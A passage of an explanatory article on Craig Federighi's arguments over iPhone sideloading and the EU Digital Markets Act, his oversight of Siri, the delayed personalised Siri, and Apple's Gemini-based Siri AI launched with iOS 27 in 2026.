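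Federighi praised the law's aims of competition and choice but said that one provision worried him, as quoted in AppleInsider's *iOS side-loading would be a gold rush for cybercriminals, says Craig Federighi* (2021). He compared the iPhone to a house that someone buys for its security system before a new law requires it to have a weak side door. On one slide, he put attacks on Android phones, which allow sideloading, at five million a month.

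He also said that others would trick or pressure people into sideloading even if they wanted to avoid the risk, in a passage quoted in 9to5Mac's *Craig Federighi vehemently speaks out against iPhone sideloading in Web Summit keynote* (2021). The provision would therefore remove the option of buying a phone that doesn't allow sideloading.

The ruling in the Epic case gives this some support. Gonzalez Rogers noted that large developers who depend on advertising must obey Apple's privacy rules or leave the App Store. If such a company could offer a popular app elsewhere, its users might have to follow it and accept weaker rules.

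Hackett and Harty (2021), in *Apple unloads a charm offensive to beat back proposed E.U. tech regulation*, granted that Apple had a point about security but said the argument disguised its interest in keeping control of apps and the fees it charges on them. More importantly, Federighi's speech warned of "unreviewed, malware-ridden software", a risk that even Epic's side had largely accepted would increase with completely unrestricted sideloading, but left out the harder question of whether Apple could review apps that other companies distributed. The judge had just found that it could.

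The Digital Markets Act became law in 2022, and its main duties applied to Apple from March 2024. Apple must let people in the EU install apps and app stores from other companies, though it may take necessary and proportionate steps to protect the device. Apple now approves each outside store and checks every app with automatic scans and human review. It also lets some established developers offer apps on their own websites. This system combines the two models from the Epic ruling.

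Apple still says the law makes iPhones less safe, and in September 2025 it called on the EU to repeal the law. The European system is a poor test of Federighi's prediction because Apple reviews the outside apps. Those reviews leave out most of Apple's content rules, so an outside store was able to start offering a pornography app in February 2025, which Apple dislikes.

### Where his arguments fit together and conflict

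In both the FBI article and the Lisbon speech, Federighi argued that a way around the iPhone's defences would end up helping criminals, however good its purpose. His defence of the image-detection plan assumed the opposite, that Apple could build a sensitive capability and keep it to one use. He could fairly say that the plan covered only photos bound for iCloud, which Apple could already read. But in 2016 he had not accepted that careful handling would make the FBI's tool safe, and his critics had the same reason to doubt Apple's safeguards.

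Federighi's testimony about the Mac is hard to reconcile with Apple's marketing unless the Mac is safer than most computers but less safe than an iPhone. His comparison with a car suggests he meant something like that. Yet Apple still lets Mac owners install software from outside its store, so it evidently tolerates some malware to preserve a freedom that Mac customers expect. Federighi's best argument is that allowing this on phones would do more harm, because people install apps more casually on them and keep more valuable data there. He could not show how much more, because Apple did not collect the iPhone figures he would have needed.

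He has also supported user choice in some cases and opposed it in others. In a 2020 interview quoted by AppleInsider, he traced Apple's view of privacy to the Apple II, whose owners kept their data on floppy disks in a shoebox. Those owners could also run any program they liked. He defended Apple's rule that apps must ask before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites as giving them a "meaningful choice", but argued that a choice about sideloading would leave them open to trickery. The risks differ, since a false banking app can do more harm than a targeted advertisement, but Apple's interests differ too. The tracking rule mainly costs other companies money, while sideloading threatens Apple's commission.

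## How did Siri and Apple's AI work come under him, and what has followed?

Federighi took charge of Siri in March 2025. He had also run it for about ten months in 2017 and 2018.

### Siri's early managers

Apple bought the start-up behind Siri in 2010 and built the assistant into the iPhone in October 2011, under Scott Forstall. After Forstall left, Eddy Cue ran it for nearly five years. In September 2017 Apple confirmed that it had moved Siri to Federighi. By then Siri was also on the Mac, the watch and the Apple TV, and many of its ordinary tasks, such as setting a timer or sending a message, depended on the operating systems he oversaw.

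In April 2018 Apple hired John Giannandrea, who had led search and AI at Google, and that July it put him in charge of Siri and the machine-learning teams. By the end of the year he was a senior vice president, the same rank as Federighi. The main addition to Siri during Federighi's ten months in charge of it was Shortcuts, shown in June 2018, which lets someone run a chain of actions in several apps with one spoken phrase. It helped people who were willing to set up the chains, but did little to improve Siri's understanding of other requests.

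### The coding assistant

Federighi was no longer responsible for Siri when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2024 that over Christmas 2022 he began experimenting with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests and completes code, and that it made him a "convert" to generative AI. iMore quoted the Journal, but its heading called the tool Microsoft Copilot, a different product that did not exist in 2022.

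According to MacRumors' *Apple's Push Into AI Allegedly Happened After Craig Federighi Tried Microsoft AI* (2024), Federighi said he had "come to appreciate" the technology. Apple then told employees to find uses for it in their products and gave them resources to do so. The Wall Street Journal relied on people familiar with the matter, as Business Insider noted. The story fits his liking for programming tools but does not show that he pushed for AI early. In May 2025 Bloomberg gave a similar account of his change of mind, but added that he had been reluctant to invest heavily in AI.

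### The Siri that did not arrive

Apple announced Apple Intelligence, its set of generative AI features, at WWDC in June 2024. The most ambitious part was a more personal Siri that would draw on the owner's messages, email and calendar, use what was on the screen, and carry out actions inside apps. In Apple's demonstration, an employee asked when her mother's flight would land. Siri found the flight details in her email and checked them against live tracking. She then asked about their lunch plans, which were in a message.

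Apple advertised these features that autumn to sell the iPhone 16. On 7 March 2025 it said they would take longer than it had thought and that it expected to release them "in the coming year". Bloomberg reported that Federighi and other executives had found in their own testing that the features did not work properly. A week later Bloomberg reported that a Siri manager had told staff the features worked only between two-thirds and 80 per cent of the time.

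Requests of this kind are hard to handle reliably because errors add up. If Siri has to find the right email, extract the flight number and look up the arrival time, and gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, it will answer correctly only about 73 per cent of the time. A user who has to check the answer saves little time by asking Siri.

Federighi explained the delay in several interviews after WWDC in June 2025. He said Apple had planned two versions of the underlying design. The simpler one was working by the 2024 conference, and he had been confident of releasing it by December or, failing that, in the spring. His engineers spent months improving it, but its limits kept them from reaching the quality customers expected, so Apple moved to the more thorough design. According to Bloomberg, he told staff that August that the abandoned version had joined two systems, one for Siri's existing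 commands and another built on a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. He said the replacement used a large language model throughout.

He also denied that Apple had shown a fake, telling the Journal that the 2024 film showed real working software. The technology news site The Information had reported in April 2025 that the demonstration surprised members of the Siri team, who had never seen working versions of some of the features. John Gruber had pointed out in March that Apple had not let any journalist try the features or even watch them in use. Federighi's account and The Information's could both be true if a prototype handled the filmed requests and little else. His explanation of why Apple stopped is credible, but it does not excuse advertising features before the company knew they would work.

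That June, he gave no date more specific than 2026. Fortune (2025) described Apple as playing catch-up in AI and suggested that the film of him speeding around in a racing car unintentionally reflected this.

### March and December 2025

Bloomberg reported on 20 March 2025 that Tim Cook had lost confidence in Giannandrea's ability to get products finished. Cook moved Siri from Giannandrea to Mike Rockwell, who had led development of the Vision Pro headset and would now report to Federighi. iClarified's *Apple Held Secret Meeting to Address AI Crisis and Siri Delays [Report]* (2026) traces the change to an internal meeting at which executives confronted the state of Apple's AI. All of this comes from unnamed sources, though Rockwell did end up reporting to Federighi.

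Giannandrea stayed at Apple and, for the next eight months, kept the teams that built its foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which its AI features run. During that time, Federighi was responsible for delivering Siri but not for Apple's own models. The Information reported that Federighi told Siri's engineers to use whatever produced the best features, including other companies' open-source models, which the group had previously kept out of finished products.

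That division ended on 1 December 2025, when Apple (2025) announced that Giannandrea was stepping down and would retire the following spring. Amar Subramanya joined as vice president of AI, reporting to Federighi, and took over foundation models, machine-learning research, and AI safety and evaluation. He came from Microsoft, after 16 years at Google, where he was head of engineering for the Gemini assistant. Cook said Federighi had been "instrumental in driving our AI efforts" and was already overseeing the personalised Siri.

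Federighi received only part of Giannandrea's organisation, and the rest went to Cue and to Sabih Khan, Apple's chief operating officer. Apple did not list the teams Cue and Khan received, but the Search and Knowledge team and the AI Infrastructure team presumably made up much of what they received, since Giannandrea had run both and neither is in Subramanya's remit. Bloomberg reported that Giannandrea's robotics team had already moved to John Ternus's hardware group in the spring.

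In *Apple's Twin Suns*, Siegler linked Federighi's new role to the news, reported the same day, that Ternus had quietly taken over design. Apple had faced the most criticism over AI and design, and it was preparing to choose Cook's successor.

People kept leaving under the new arrangement. MacDailyNews' *Latest blow to Apple* (2026) reported in January that at least four AI researchers and a senior Siri executive had left in recent weeks. In February, Bloomberg reported that the new Siri had run into trouble in testing and that some features might be delayed again, to iOS 27.

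### Siri AI and Google

In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Apple's next foundation models would be based on Google's Gemini models. Apple showed the result, Siri AI, at WWDC on 8 June. Federighi and three of his managers explained it to reporters that afternoon. 9to5Mac's *Craig Federighi details Apple’s collaboration with Google for Siri AI* includes much of what he and Subramanya said.

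Software on the device, called the System Orchestrator, coordinates each request. It can use an index of the owner's personal content, what is on the screen, and actions that apps make available. Models on the device handle speech and images and can answer some requests themselves. If a request needs more than these models can provide, the orchestrator contacts a larger model on a server. For current events and general knowledge, Siri uses an Apple service instead of Google Search.

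Suppose someone looking at a message about a concert says, "Put this in my calendar." The orchestrator could supply the text on the screen and the calendar's action for creating an event, and a model on the phone might handle the rest. If the person then asks for a plan for the whole weekend that fits around the concert, the orchestrator might send that request to a server, without the user having to choose where it runs.

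Subramanya described five models:

| Model | Where it runs | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AFM Core | On the device | General on-device work |
| AFM Core Advanced | On the device | More demanding features, such as expressive voices |
| AFM Cloud | Apple's servers | Fast, economical answers to most server requests |
| AFM Cloud Image | Apple's servers | Making and editing images |
| AFM Cloud Pro | Nvidia chips in Google's cloud | Complex reasoning and tasks that use several tools |

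AFM stands for Apple Foundation Model. AFM Core uses its whole network for every word it produces, while AFM Core Advanced uses only part of its network at a time, so it can be larger without being proportionally slower. Apple built all the AFM models except Cloud Pro for its own chips, trained them on proprietary data and refined them by teaching them to imitate the answers of Google's best Gemini models. Subramanya said Cloud Pro was similar in quality to the leading Gemini models.

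All the server models run under Private Cloud Compute, which Apple introduced in 2024. Ordinary cloud services can usually read and keep what customers send. Under Apple's system, a device sends its request only to a server that can prove it is running software Apple has approved. The server uses the data to answer and then discards it, and outside researchers can inspect the software to check this.

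At the same conference Federighi called privacy in AI "non-negotiable", as Rechsteiner (2026) recalled in *Bericht*. An obvious objection was that Apple now relied on Google, which makes most of its money from advertising. Welch (2026), in *Apple Downplays Concerns Using Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy*, reported Federighi's reply that Apple did not use the models Google gives its own customers, Google's assistant, or the infrastructure through which Google serves its models. Federighi also said that requests to Siri were "never stored" and "never accessible to anyone".

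This is a good answer to the fear that Siri passes questions to Gemini and Google keeps them. It is less complete about the hardware, since Cloud Pro runs in Google's data centres. Sebastien Marineau-Mes, another of Federighi's managers, said Apple's devices would communicate only with software that Apple had signed. People who use Cloud Pro therefore have to trust that this software keeps Google out. Even with these safeguards, Apple still depends on a competitor for the quality of its models.

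Federighi's position on chatbots had changed more clearly. In June 2025 he and Greg Joswiak, Apple's head of marketing, had dismissed the idea of a "bolted-on" chatbot. A year later Apple offered a Siri app in which people can start a conversation and resume it later. Asked what had changed, Federighi said Apple saw Siri as "an integral but conversational tool" and not as a separate chatbot. People can also call up Siri while writing or from menus throughout the system, which partly supports his description. But an app for holding and resuming conversations with an AI is what most people mean by a chatbot, and Welch called the change a reversal.

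Rockwell was more direct about the delays. He acknowledged them and said Apple's earlier attempts to rebuild Siri had not met its standards.

### What has shipped

Apple released Siri AI with iOS 27 on 14 September 2026, still labelling it a beta. It had first shown the personalised Siri more than two years earlier. By late October the assistant also supported French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish.

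Early opinions of the new Siri were mostly favourable. After a month with the test version, Christoffel (2026) wrote in *iOS 27’s new Siri delivers in every single way I’d hoped for* that it delivered in all the main ways he had wanted. In *Siri AI and Apple’s Trickle-Up Strategy*, Viticci (2026) called it "a much better Siri", expected it to be a great success, and thought its chatbot abilities would seriously threaten OpenAI. Smith (2026) was less enthusiastic in *iOS 27 preview*, finding it practical but plain.

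The technology writer David Pogue tried 125 requests in launch week, and *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone* (Christoffel, 2026) reports the results. They give a good idea of Siri's range but less evidence of whether the same request works every time, which was the problem in 2025. Apple has not published a success rate to compare with the figure of two-thirds to 80 per cent.

Developers testing iOS 27.3 can already have Siri carry out some tasks in apps, but fuller control of Apple's own apps is still months away, according to AppleInsider's *Siri AI won't get more control of Apple apps until Spring 2027* (2026).

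### A new chief executive

Ternus became chief executive on 1 September 2026, two weeks before Siri AI's release. He had run hardware engineering and, before taking over, reorganised that group around a new AI platform meant to speed up its work, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by 9to5Mac. People who knew him said he relied more on instinct than on consensus. Hardy (2026) reported in *John Ternus plans to accelerate Apple product launches* that by the end of September he wanted Apple to launch more products more often, with a leaner organisation. Other executives, as well as Federighi, were therefore under pressure to speed up.

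On 8 November Bloomberg's Mark Gurman reported that Ternus had told Federighi in a confidential meeting to "accelerate" the software plans and move quickly beyond the bare minimum of improvements to Siri. According to Rechsteiner's summary of the report, Ternus was frustrated that Apple did not treat AI as urgently as its competitors did. Gurman described Federighi as an AI sceptic who worried about privacy, safety, jobs and the effects on society. Gurman also reported complaints that Federighi plans 12 to 18 months ahead, while the hardware groups plan several years ahead, and that he often argues with people who disagree until they give up.

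The account rests on one reporter's unnamed sources. Apple had not commented when Schock (2026), in *Apple*, covered it that day, and Federighi has not replied publicly since. AppleInsider's *Apple leadership may have differing views on AI strategy* (2026) questioned how much difference the reported battles had made, since Apple seemed to have kept to the strategy Giannandrea set nearly a decade earlier.

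Parts of the description fit what Federighi has said and done. His public insistence on privacy is consistent with the reported concerns, as is the earlier report that he was slow to invest in AI. The story about GitHub Copilot does not contradict this, because a programmer can like AI as a tool and still worry about giving it a billion people's messages. The complaint about his planning horizon is harder to judge. Hardware managers have to look further ahead because chips take years to design, while Apple releases new software every year. But a company that trains its own models also needs to plan beyond one release, and the Siri of 2024 suffered from a design chosen to meet a near deadline.

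The complaint about his arguing seems to conflict with the 2013 portrait of him as a patient consensus builder. He may have changed as he gained authority, or people who disagree with him may feel worn down by long discussions that those who agree with him see as consensus-building.

Gurman's newsletter also suggested what Ternus might want beyond minimal improvements. According to MacDailyNews' *Apple explores agentic AI for Siri so it can finish tasks* (2026), which relayed the newsletter, Apple is exploring a Siri that can handle ongoing tasks, remember what the user wants done and work towards it without a new command for each step. It might arrive with iOS 28 in 2027. Such an assistant would have to be more reliable than one that answers questions, because it could make several mistakes before the user checked. It would also need standing access to personal data, so Federighi's reported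 concerns would matter more.

Later in November, Apple reportedly cut jobs in the Siri group, affecting people who worked on older infrastructure rather than on the systems behind the rebuilt assistant (Levytam, 2026, *Apple Reportedly Cuts Siri Jobs Tied to Older Infrastructure*).

Rockwell "continues to seriously consider stepping down", according to Gurman, quoted in MacRumors' *Apple's Siri Boss May Leave* (2026), and could leave Apple altogether in 2027. Gurman had reported in April that Rockwell was thinking of leaving but was unlikely to go before the Siri overhaul was finished. In a second article, *Bericht*, Rechsteiner (2026) wrote that Subramanya and Marineau-Mes would probably divide his work. Marineau-Mes already reports to Federighi, and some people inside Apple reportedly see him as Federighi's possible successor. Rechsteiner also advised caution, because Gurman had reported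 in December 2025 that Johny Srouji, the head of Apple's chip group, might leave. Srouji promptly denied it in a memo to staff and is now Apple's chief hardware officer.
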